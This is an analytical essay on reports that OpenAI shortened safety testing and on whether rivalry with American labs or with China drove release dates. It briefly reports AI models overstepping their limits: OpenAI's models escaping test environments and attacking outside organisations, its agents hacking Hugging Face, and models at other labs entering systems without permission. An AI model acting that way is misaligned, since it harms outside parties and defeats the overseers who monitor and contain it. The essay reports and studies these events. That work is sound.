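On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its newest models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes the newspaper's eight sources as OpenAI staff or outside testers, who said such work would normally take several months. The model being tested was o3, a successor to o1. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, the comparison that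 other outlets repeated most. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week and quotes one of them as saying that this was the time to be more cautious.

The six-month figure is solid, because Altman gave the Senate much the same one in 2023, but it may not be the best baseline. GPT-4o got about a week of testing in 2024, so testing time had already fallen from months to days nearly a year before the eight people spoke. Their account adds that the short tests had continued. Held had said after GPT-4o that OpenAI would allocate more time, and if the eight are right, the company had either not done so or had stopped.

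METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had weeks rather than days. It wrote that it got access to o3 and a smaller model three weeks before release, according to *Safety Versus Profits* in Architecture & Governance, but it tested an earlier checkpoint. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the released model was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were practically identical to the released model; both may be right about different releases.

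Some complaints were about the depth of the tests, which extra days alone would not have fixed. OpenAI had promised to check whether people could adapt its models for misuse, such as making a biological weapon. That requires special data, outside experts and a copy of the model retrained for the purpose. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older and weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, which OpenAI had already released, included such a result for GPT-4o but for nothing newer. Skipping the work saves money and expert labour as well as time, so a fixed launch date can't be the whole reason for skipping it.

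The Decoder writes that the sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with competitors like Meta, Google and xAI. City AM lists the same three companies as background, without attributing the list to the sources. It is therefore a little uncertain whether the testers named these rivals or journalists added the names after the testers mentioned competition. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), on Investing.com, mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, again in the outlet's own description of the market.

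One source said OpenAI wanted the technology out faster because demand for it had grown, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. A company with eager customers might well hurry even without a serious competitor, because it loses sales each week it waits.

Pressure from three companies at once is also a vaguer cause than a conference on a known date. Nobody linked the timing of o3 to a particular launch by Meta, Google or xAI. General competition could explain why all of OpenAI's tests got shorter over the years, but it explains less well why o3 got a few days of testing when it might have got a few weeks.

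OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. It did not dispute the number of days the testers reported, at least in The Decoder's summary. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required retraining a model to test for misuse, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. The point about automation is partly fair. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it can do much less to speed up experts looking for a danger that nobody has written a question for.

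### GPT-5.2, December 2025

In mid-November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best models on several public rankings. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling employees to put off less important projects and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI delayed its advertising plans and other projects. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) points out that Google had declared its own code red in response to ChatGPT three years earlier.

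That Friday The Verge reported, citing an unstated number of sources familiar with the company's plans, that OpenAI had brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward to 9 December. OpenAI had planned to release the model later in the month, according to Sun (2025), *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* relays The Verge's report that pressure from competitors persuaded the company to change the date. OpenAI released the model on 11 December.

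Unusually, its executives disputed this on the record. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, acknowledged that the code red had helped with the release but said it was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn adds in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) that selected customers had already been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before Altman's memo. Max Schwarzer, who led post-training, told reporters that the company had talked about "this specific week" many months before, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*. Simo also denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said the model was safer than its predecessors, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

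Much of this rebuts the idea that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in ten days, which The Verge's sources had not claimed. They said only that the release date had moved, and Schwarzer directly contradicts them on that point. Perhaps both are partly right. OpenAI could have tentatively planned the release for that week long before, let it slip towards the end of the month, and returned to the earlier date after Gemini 3. According to Sun, OpenAI's release dates often shift because of development problems, a shortage of servers or a rival's announcement. Altman's memo had already promised a new reasoning model for the following week, so if OpenAI did change the date, it had probably done so by 1 December.

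The code red is weaker evidence than its name suggests. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen said OpenAI had declared several before, whenever its leaders wanted staff to concentrate on one goal. A spokesperson said this one applied to ChatGPT as a product, not only to the release of new models.

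None of this is evidence that OpenAI shortened the safety tests. If the testers had already finished, an earlier launch would not have taken any testing time from them. The closest hint is a report in The Information on 2 December that a model code-named Garlic still needed more training, testing and safety evaluations. If Garlic was GPT-5.2, the testers had little more than a week left. But news outlets disagree about whether it was. Kahn treats the two as the same model and notes that Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic the day before the launch. VentureBeat describes Garlic as a separate project for early 2026. It would also be odd for customers to have had GPT-5.2 for weeks if OpenAI had not finished training it.

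At the same briefing, Simo announced that OpenAI was postponing its planned "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026 because the company was still working on telling teenagers from adults. So OpenAI delayed a release over a safety problem in the same month as the code red, though postponing one feature is a smaller setback than postponing the model that was supposed to catch up with Google.

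### Models tested in 2026

In the most recent case, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives some months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The two employees said no additional protections followed, according to the full text in DT Next.

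The reporters had seen the employees' emails, so there is little doubt that someone gave the warning. It is less clear whether the reporters had also seen the executives' answer or only heard about it from the two employees, who were not authorised to speak. This matters because the explanation for the hurry comes from that answer.

Nobody said how long these tests lasted. The employees wanted closer monitoring of the models during the tests rather than more days, although setting up new monitoring would presumably have taken some time. The reason they were given was the product schedule, with no mention of a rival, an investor or a customer. Joshua Saxe, an expert quoted in the article, said that OpenAI had focused more on "beating its competitors" than on securing its systems, but he was an executive at another security company, not an insider. Any of several things might have set the date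 that the executives were trying to meet.

OpenAI's models later got out of their test environments and attacked outside organisations. The employees had warned about the stage where this went wrong, which gives their warning some weight in hindsight. It doesn't show that the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attacks, or that executives would have approved that monitoring if the release date had been later.

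Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was committed to safety, had internal channels for reporting concerns, and took such reports seriously. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security and had slowed some AI development. In the published reply, he neither confirmed nor denied what the executives wrote. OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models, and the day before the article appeared it said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised.

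Some of the pressure to slow down came from the staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, had both moved to Anthropic in 2024. American labs compete for researchers as well as users, and if Freedman is right, competing for researchers can make them more cautious.

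A few days after the Times report, David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI, published a complaint in The Atlantic under his own name. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. A spokesperson answered that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

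Robinson blamed "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. His essay doesn't count as a sixth case because he was criticising a habit rather than one release. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he thought critics had to look deeper than rules and laws, to the company's culture. On this view, a month with little competition from Google would not help much, because people who are used to fixing problems after launch will launch early anyway.

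Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, did name competitors. According to The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*, he described a "three-horse race" with Google and Anthropic towards artificial general intelligence, and a "mad-dash sprint" in which a small team built the coding product Codex in seven weeks. But he was talking about how quickly OpenAI builds things, and he also said that many of its staff work on safety.

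### The five cases together

| Models | Testing time | Sources | Cause they gave | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week (Washington Post) or nine days (Fortune) | Three anonymous people in the Post, several in Fortune | A date set by leaders (Post), chosen because of Google's conference (Fortune) | It cut no corners, and only safety and readiness decide its dates |
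| o1, September 2024 | Not given | One anonymous person | Altman's wish to impress investors | Two board members called the evaluations rigorous |
| o3, April 2025 | Days, against six months for GPT-4 | Eight people, staff and outside testers | Pressure from Meta, Google and xAI, and growing demand | Automation helped it balance speed and thoroughness |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Not given | Anonymous, number not stated | Google's Gemini 3, as the reason for an earlier date | It had discussed that week many months before |
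| Models tested in 2026 | Not given | Two anonymous employees, with emails that reporters saw | The need to release on time | It takes concerns seriously and has slowed some work |

Only GPT-4o and o3 clearly meet the definition of rushed testing. GPT-4o's testers asked for more time, and o3's testers got far less time than OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4. For the other three cases, nobody has published how long testing took, and the sources described an early launch, a changed date or a refusal to add safeguards.

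Published accounts give American rivals as a cause of the hurry in three of the five cases. The link is fairly specific for GPT-4o, where two events fell on consecutive days, but general for o3. For GPT-5.2 it is specific but disputed, and it concerns a date. The accounts attribute the hurry over o1 to investors and the hurry over the 2026 models to the product calendar. No source blamed a Chinese company in any of the five cases, as far as the accounts distinguish what sources said from what reporters added.

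The product calendar is the cause easiest to misread. The Post's sources said only that leaders had set a date, and if Fortune had not then asked where that date came from, GPT-4o would look just like the 2026 case. The 2026 date may also have been a response to a rival. It may equally have come from a funding round, a promise to a large customer, or someone simply putting it in a plan. People who run tests are well placed to judge that a deadline was too early, but they often don't know who or what was behind it.

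### Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Unlike the complaints about OpenAI, those about the other frontier labs in 2025 were mostly about missing or late paperwork. Google published the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, Meta's report on Llama 4 was vague, and xAI had still not published one for Grok 3, according to Architecture & Governance. A late report might mean that the testers had not finished by launch day, or that they had finished but nobody had written up the results.

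Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who was working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's release of a Grok model "utterly reckless" because the company had published no safety report, according to The Vanguard. He worked for a competitor and had no way of knowing how long xAI's tests had lasted. In City AM's article on o3, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said of AI companies in general that "they're all in a rush". He may be right, but he gave no example from another lab.

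Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that some of their models got out of test environments or into systems they had no permission to enter. Axios reports that in Anthropic's case someone had accidentally given the models internet access they were not supposed to have at that stage. The reported cause of that testing failure was a mistake, not a deadline.

The closest thing to an inside account from Google comes from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He said in 2025 that if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT first, Google might have launched its own chatbot a few months later. Google had held back because the product "still had a lot of issues", as Goldman quotes him. Pichai was talking about whether people would have accepted a flawed product from Google, and he did not mention safety tests.

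None of these accounts from Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI links a shortened test to a named cause. That is no reason to think those labs hurry less. OpenAI has had an unusual number of public quarrels and departures, and it makes the best-known chatbot, so reporters have had more sources there and more reason to look for them. The causes in the table all concern OpenAI, so they can't show whether testers at its competitors would give the same reasons.

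## Where Chinese competition does appear in accounts of release decisions

At least once, Altman publicly linked OpenAI's release dates to a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. It also published R1's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers. A week later, Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price, that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and that "we will pull up some releases."

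Altman was addressing the public rather than lawmakers, and he linked Chinese competition to release dates himself, whereas Cruz brought up China at the Senate hearing that May. The post is therefore better evidence that China affects release dates than anything Altman said at the hearing. But he didn't name the releases or say how far OpenAI would move them.

### The releases after R1

OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it probably wasn't one of the releases Altman meant. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he had announced that o3-mini was finished and would ship in about two weeks, so OpenAI kept to its schedule. In the same announcement he thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested the model, so their work, at least, seems to have ended before R1's release could have shortened it.

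A better candidate is deep research, a tool that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report. OpenAI launched it with little notice on 2 February, for subscribers to its most expensive plan, and published the safety report on 25 February, when it extended the tool to more customers. The three-week delay may be a sign of hurry, or OpenAI may have thought the safety report was unnecessary for a small first group of users. Either way, the delay does not show how long the testers had or whether OpenAI had once planned a later launch.

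As with GPT-5.2, an earlier launch did not necessarily mean shorter tests. To show that R1 shortened a test, someone would have to know how long OpenAI planned, before 20 January, to test a model and how long it then tested that model.

Chinese competition did not stop OpenAI from later delaying its own open-weight model, which would compete directly with DeepSeek's because both companies let people download the weights for free. On 11 July 2025, a week before the planned launch, Altman postponed the release so that OpenAI could run more safety tests, explaining that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. Chinese companies were releasing strong open models that summer, so the competition had hardly eased. This was a special case, however, since OpenAI can withdraw or patch an ordinary model that runs on its own servers, and may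 therefore be less willing to delay one for testing.

### Retellings that added China

The Financial Times published its report on the hurried testing of o3 in April 2025, less than three months after DeepSeek released R1. In their versions of the story, the technology site ZDNet and some of the pages that followed it soon cited competition from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. The Decoder and City AM had named Meta, Google and xAI.

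TechBriefly, for example, wrote that the rush "is attributed to" OpenAI's wish to keep its competitive edge, especially as open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek gained ground. It didn't say who made this attribution. The surrounding sentences credit the eight staff and testers with other claims, so a quick reader would assume that they had blamed DeepSeek too.

The explanation is reasonable, since DeepSeek was a serious competitor, as Altman had acknowledged in January. But it is a journalist's explanation of why a company might hurry, which is different from a tester's account of why it did. A company that charges for access can respond to open-weight models by cutting its prices, giving away a model of its own, or trying to stay ahead on quality, and only the last clearly calls for faster launches. The Decoder's version is the safer guide to what the testers said because it attributes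 the list of rivals to them, although it too is a second-hand summary.

In November 2026, the retelling of an Axios report introduced China in much the same way. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Staff who knew what releasing these models would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Employees at more than one frontier lab thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

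China does not come up in this report, whether from the employees, the company spokespeople or Mills. It is also absent from Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a close Ukrainian rendering, and from Business Today's *Stop training new models*, a shorter English one. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, which credits Axios in its headline, does mention China. It adds that executives including Altman and Amodei warn that China could overtake American companies if the United States refuses to develop very powerful AI, and that President Trump called the appeals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the country against China. A short description attached to the page describes the companies' leaders as focusing on "growth, investment, and the race with China".

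Altman has made similar arguments in public, so the addition may be fair as background, but The New Voice of Ukraine cites no occasion when either executive said this. Mills reported a fear about profits, but someone who read only this version would probably conclude that two dozen insiders had described researchers worrying about safety and managers citing China in response.

China's absence from the original shouldn't carry too much weight either, because Mills could print only a little of what more than two dozen people said, and some of them may have talked about China. The report also describes a debate among staff about whether to release future frontier models at all, not a hurried test. Some wanted to stop training new models. The staff feared a choice that executives might make later. An Anthropic spokesperson gave some evidence against that fear, noting that the company had delayed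 pre-training, the long first stage of training, on a recent model to allow for more security.

One option under discussion is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell limited access for business, science and mathematics. A lab racing China to have the most capable system could keep its model unreleased without falling behind, so that race gives it little reason to hurry the launch. But a model that nobody can buy does little to win customers abroad, the goal of the race as Smith defined it for the Senate. Profits also depend on having something to sell, so it makes sense that employees worried about a premature release would think of profits first.

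### Who raised China in September 2026

Two months before that report, industry insiders told Axios that the race "between labs, companies and countries" may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). This is the closest that people described as insiders come to blaming foreign competition in the 2026 coverage discussed here, but it is still fairly vague. The wording is the reporter's paraphrase, countries come third in the list, and "industry insiders" may include investors and executives as well as people who test models. The headline says that safety may always take a back seat to "market domination".

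The Wall Street Journal's account that month, reproduced in Hindustan Times as *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, cited both Chinese competition and the domestic rivalry. The subheading describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing "with each other and China" while they race to go public. The reporters later write that Chinese competition has "further raised the stakes".

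In both places the claim is the reporters' own. They then report that the Trump administration had justified its light regulation by arguing that American dominance over China mattered most. American officials feared that if China controlled more powerful AI, it could become the world's main supplier and gain diplomatic and military strength. These are reasons for a government to want fast development, but they don't explain why a particular company released a particular model when it did.

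The employees in the account were focused on Anthropic. It opens with OpenAI researchers celebrating because, according to the company, an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard questions in mathematics. They had tried the experiment after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already succeeded, and people inside the company saw the result as a victory in a commercial race. Competition from a domestic rival directly changed what OpenAI's staff did, though it prompted a research experiment, not a release or a shortened test.

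The same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he feared that the company and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In this account, neither man's warning concerned China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier, said that the companies were moving dangerously fast to gain market share.

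Investors were another source of pressure. Anthropic filed confidential paperwork for its share offering in June, and OpenAI announced its own filing less than two weeks later. Both tentatively aimed to sell shares as early as the end of the year. Investors will presumably compare the two, which gives each a reason to show its best models. But according to Hindustan Times, some sceptics thought mounting costs gave both companies a financial reason to wait, and suspected that this explained the talk of safety.

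At the end of that week Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all agreed that development needed to slow down. President Trump dismissed the warnings the next day, telling reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up things that wouldn't happen. So in this account it is the government that cites China as a reason not to slow down.

### Three different roles

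People who say that China makes American labs hurry may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a Chinese company caused a particular release date, that Chinese competition is a general reason for speed, or that managers mention China when their staff object.

A Chinese launch caused a release date if the lab would otherwise have chosen another one. The best evidence would be a plan from before the launch and a changed plan from after it. Altman's post about R1 announced a change but didn't give the original dates. Those dates matter because, without them, a release that was already planned can look like a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after the post, but Altman had already promised the model for about then.

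Chinese competition could also be a more general reason for speed. Leaders who think Chinese developers are close behind may plan more launches each year and allow less time for each, even if no single date depends on a Chinese release. In an online question session on 31 January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in previous years, which suggests that DeepSeek had at least changed how he saw the competition. This is compatible with everything the insiders said about Google, since leaders could speed up releases overall because of China and still choose a particular week because of a conference in California.

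Competition from China and rivalry among American labs would both lead to short tests, so the short tests alone don't show which was responsible. GPT-4o's hurried tests came eight months before R1, so alarm about R1 can't have started the shortening, though it could have helped keep later tests short. Testers often don't know why executives chose a release date, so they can't settle the question.

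Testers are much better witnesses to the third possibility, since they would have heard the justification. Two published accounts from OpenAI, about GPT-4o and about the models tested in 2026, include an answer from management, which reportedly did not mention China in either case. Even if a manager did give China as the reason, that would not prove much about why the date was chosen. The manager might believe it, or might have found that employees are less willing to dispute a national security reason than a product schedule.

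## Whether the two sets of statements contradict each other

OpenAI's executives cited China or an authoritarian rival when speaking to lawmakers, while insiders attributed the company's hurried releases to American labs, investors or the product calendar. This difference would be damning if the two groups gave incompatible explanations of the same decision, but it would mean much less if they were talking about different things.

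### Three kinds of divergence

A company can have several reasons for a launch date, so two statements that give different reasons for the same date can both be true. But if one executive says a model would have come out later without pressure from DeepSeek, and another says DeepSeek made no difference to the date, their statements contradict each other.

Selective emphasis means telling each audience about only one of two real causes. Even if every statement is true, listeners can come away with a false idea of how much each cause mattered.

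People may also be answering different questions. A senator asks what rules would suit the country, while a reporter asks why testers got one week with a particular model. Citing China could be a reasonable answer to the senator even if China had nothing to do with the length of the testing.

It can be hard to tell a contradiction from selective emphasis. In an imagined case, an executive named Ann tells senators that her company had to launch a model in May because a Chinese lab was about to overtake it, but tells her staff that it had to launch then because of Google's conference. She contradicts herself if she presents each as the decisive reason. If both events worried her and she told each audience only about the one it cared about, it is selective emphasis. It would help to know whether she would have kept the date if Google had cancelled its conference. If she would have moved it,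 China alone was not enough to fix the date, and her answer to the senators was incomplete at best.

Ben believes that American labs stay ahead of China because they compete so fiercely with one another. He tells senators that the country must not fall behind and tells his staff that they must beat Google. Even if his theory is wrong, these statements don't contradict each other, because he is answering different questions. He could make both statements to either audience without retracting anything.

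Clara mentions China only when a bill is pending. A sincere person might do the same, because legislators mostly ask companies about national policy when they are considering legislation. If she also worries about China in staff meetings and in years when no bill is pending, her statements to legislators are selective emphasis. If China plays no part in any of her decisions, she is giving lawmakers a reason she doesn't hold, so she fits none of the three kinds. She could do this for years without contradicting herself, as long as she never linked China to a launch that her staff could talk about.

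### Which kind fits OpenAI

Most of OpenAI's published statements fit Ben's case better than Ann's, because the executives and the insiders were answering different questions. Altman's exchange with Cruz was about a hypothetical approval process, and the company's letter on SB 1047 was about which level of government should regulate. Neither explained a launch, as the insiders did, and the insiders offered no view, in the remarks reporters quoted, on how the United States should compete with China.

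Some evidence also suggests selective emphasis. In 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI's reply mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the reply's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The reply gives the impression that China is OpenAI's only serious competitor, while the insiders' accounts barely mention Chinese labs. But the proposals covered topics such as data centres, copyright and government use of AI, so the document can't show what OpenAI thought when it set a release date.

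Google used similar language in its own reply, describing a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. OpenAI's executives are therefore not alone in making this argument. But nearly all the insiders' accounts are about OpenAI, so nobody can yet make the same comparison for Google.

The clearest contradiction in the evidence is between what OpenAI told the public about release dates and what its testers say happened, and it doesn't involve China. OpenAI's claim that only safety and readiness decide its release dates can't be true if, as Fortune's sources said, the company chose GPT-4o's date largely because of Google's conference. Five days after that launch, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X to Jan Leike's criticisms. They wrote that they didn't yet know when more capable models would reach the company's safety bar, and "it's ok if that pushes out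 release timelines", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports. They were talking about future models, so the post doesn't directly conflict with Murati's refusal to move the GPT-4o date.

None of the executives quoted in the coverage of the five hurried cases blamed China for a particular shortened test. Altman's post about DeepSeek's R1 came closest, but it did not mention testing. An executive may have said more in an interview or investor call that this coverage missed. On the evidence so far, though, the two sets of statements differ but do not contradict each other about China.

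### Four explanations

Several quite different things could produce this divergence. They predict different patterns in what people say and in what companies write down privately.

| Explanation | What we would expect people to say | What we would expect in internal papers |
|---|---|---|
| Executives tailor the message to the audience | China comes up mostly where a company wants something from government | Little about China |
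| Executives sincerely believe in two linked races | China comes up with every audience, including staff | China as a reason for the overall pace, American rivals as reasons for dates |
| Insiders see only the nearest deadline | Senior people give wider reasons than testers do | China in executives' memos, only dates in testers' emails |
| Reporters hear from an unusual group of insiders | Contented staff, if asked, would mention China more often | China more often than in the press accounts |

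The argument that AI companies tailor their statements about China rests on how often those statements accompany a request. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. During the fight over SB 1047, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

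These examples show that the argument is useful, but people write lobbying material to persuade, so we would expect it to mention China whether or not the writers believed what they wrote. What the same people say when they want nothing from government would be more informative. Altman's post about R1 counts a little against the simplest version of tailoring, in which companies bring up China only when addressing government, since he named a Chinese company to the general public.

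Critics of the industry have noticed other messages that change with the audience. In September 2026 a New York legislator complained of "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The article is about labs that call their technology dangerous while making a great deal of money from it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds a theme of "AI nationalism" in the testimony. It also points out that appeals to protect small businesses seem inconsistent with the largest technology companies' habit of buying start-ups or hiring away their founders. None of this is about release dates, but it makes it more believable that companies generally tailor their messages to their audience.

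There is also decent evidence that the companies' argument about China is sincere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. Amodei has argued this at length in essays for general readers, as one would expect of someone who believes it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* attacks the race argument but accepts that national security concerns lie behind it as well as commercial interests, and Transformer grants that some advocates are true believers. These concessions deserve some weight because they come from critics. The 2017 conversation can also be read as a sign of sincerity, since it shows that Altman was talking about China eight years before Cruz questioned him.

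The the view that executives sincerely believe their arguments about China is very hard to refute. If rivalry among American labs keeps the country ahead, then any launch aimed at Google also helps the country compete with China. But the view does make one prediction that could prove false: executives who worry about China this much will sometimes say so in private, when no legislator is listening.

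The link between the two races may also run the other way. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that OpenAI's release of o1 showed everyone that reasoning models worked, even though the company said little about its methods. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If they are right, OpenAI's hurry to impress investors with o1 may have helped create the Chinese competition that Altman was responding to the following January.

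### Research on the language of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race, and listed the temptation to cut corners among the dangers. They wrote that the talk reflected real changes, because industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and states such as China were announcing ambitious goals. Their distinction is useful here because a company that wrongly believes it is in a race can still cut corners.

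Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote his account of the assumptions behind the strongest version of the race argument, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its lead indefinitely or extend it. He finds it plausible that this will become true at some stage. But Transformer reports that he calls it a "dangerous fiction" to say that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive lead.

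If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the executives were describing a race with China that mostly doesn't exist, while the insiders were describing a plainly real commercial rivalry. This wouldn't make the executives dishonest, since they could sincerely misjudge China's aims and hurry their staff as a result.

An article in Transformer gives some of the evidence for his view. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power for building either. The article is not independent support, because it draws on a forthcoming paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic.

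The same article concedes that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Beijing's intentions are also a poor guide to the pressure on a product team. An American lab choosing a launch date has to consider which competing products its customers can use next month. DeepSeek's app would have climbed the download charts whether or not any Chinese official wanted a race to AGI. So Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument counts more against claims about a national contest than against the possibility that a Chinese company affects an American release date.

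Later writers have developed the point about consequences. *Against racing to AGI* says the rhetoric has shifted towards a race but doubts that one is under way. Arbel and Tokson think an attempt to win a race would weaken safety, either by putting real pressure on labs or by giving those that neglect safety "a convenient alibi". They don't say which is more common. Real pressure would fit sincere belief, while an alibi would fit tailoring, since managers would be using China to excuse choices they had made for other reasons.

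*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. If that happens, the existing insider accounts will become less useful for explaining later launches. A tester's truthful account blaming Google for a hurried launch in 2024 would be little evidence of why one was hurried in 2028.

### Who talks to reporters, and what they can see

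The other two explanations concern the insiders. Testers know the deadline but often not the reason for it, as the accounts of GPT-4o suggested. Limited knowledge can also lead people to name the wrong domestic cause. A tester who sees that the launch is the day before Google's conference can conclude that the conference determined the date, without hearing this from anyone who chose it.

Reporters also influence the answers, since someone writing about OpenAI's competition with Google will ask about Google. If a source mentions three pressures, the article may include only one, and readers can't tell that the others were left out.

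The insiders' accounts also depend on who agrees to talk. All the current and former employees who spoke to Kahn and colleagues asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure clauses in their employment or exit agreements. The same reporters found current employees who were not unhappy and who hoped for fewer arguments now that colleagues they considered too academic, or too worried about safety to release anything, were leaving. Contented employees have no complaint to take to a journalist, so we rarely hear how they would explain a deadline.

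Some people also stay quiet for financial reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Todor Markov, one of 12 former employees who sought to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot if the lawsuit succeeded. Witnesses are more credible when they speak against their own financial interest, but others who know as much have presumably decided not to take the risk.

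A dispute in October 2026 shows how uncertain the risk can be. OpenAI had just fired three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job.

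Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied doing so. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

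OpenAI denied punishing the three researchers for their views. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. The leaders said the company did not fire people for raising concerns. They also said they agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and were finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specific reasons.

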